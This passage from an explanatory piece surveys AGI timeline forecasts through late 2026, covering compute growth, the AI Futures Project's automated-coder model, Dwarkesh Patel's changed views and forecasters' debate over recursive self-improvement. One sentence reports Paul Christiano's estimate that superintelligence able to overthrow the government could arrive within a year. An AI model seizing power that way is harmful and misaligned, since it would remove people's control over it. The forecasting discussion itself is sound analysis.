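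Growth in the supply of chips showed little sign of slowing by 2026. The 80,000 Hours piece *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites an Epoch AI finding that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold a year. That includes chips that serve customers as well as those that train models.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Newer forecasting models still use effective compute, but many no longer take the threshold from biology. The AI Futures Project, a group that includes the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, tries to predict the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The group's original model used METR's time horizons to set the effective compute required. The forecaster decides how long a task such an AI must handle, then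 works out how much additional effective compute is needed.

Hardware prices still affect the later dates in this model. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that the model has compute and the number of researchers growing more slowly in later years. So if the automated coder doesn't arrive while spending is rising fast, the possible arrival dates spread over many more years.

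In early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. The group moved its dates slightly earlier again later in the year. 80,000 Hours describes a wider shift, from scepticism about short timelines in 2025 to many experts predicting in early 2026 that AI would soon start to improve itself explosively. Chips were getting more expensive over the same months, so falling prices can't have caused these changes.

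Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind is one of the best documented. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and then the best experts in every field by 2030. He cited AI's rapid progress in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics, and evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research, including a three-month study that METR carried out inside Anthropic.

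In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) argues that current models learn poorly on the job, which limits their productivity, and that it is naive to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all office work. His forecast relies on AI research being easier to automate than most other jobs.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano saw a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slowed down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would arrive within a year. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but he doesn't expect progress to stall before then. He expects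 AI in 2027 to beat any video game sold on Steam and to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

Much of the disagreement among forecasters is about whether AI researchers could keep improving AI without many more chips. The usual test is how much efficiency rises when total research effort doubles. If efficiency more than doubles, each round of improvement can speed up the next, and progress could explode on existing hardware. Published estimates fall on both sides of this threshold. Epoch AI's essay points out that these estimates leave out gains that need larger training runs, and that many ideas work on small models but fail on large ones, so researchers need expensive experiments to tell which are good. Its author expects compute shortages to slow progress substantially, but still gives about a 15% chance that, once AI automates AI research, methods will improve by five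 orders of magnitude in a single year. At the chip trend of 1.4-fold a year, cheaper hardware would take 34 years to provide the same gain.
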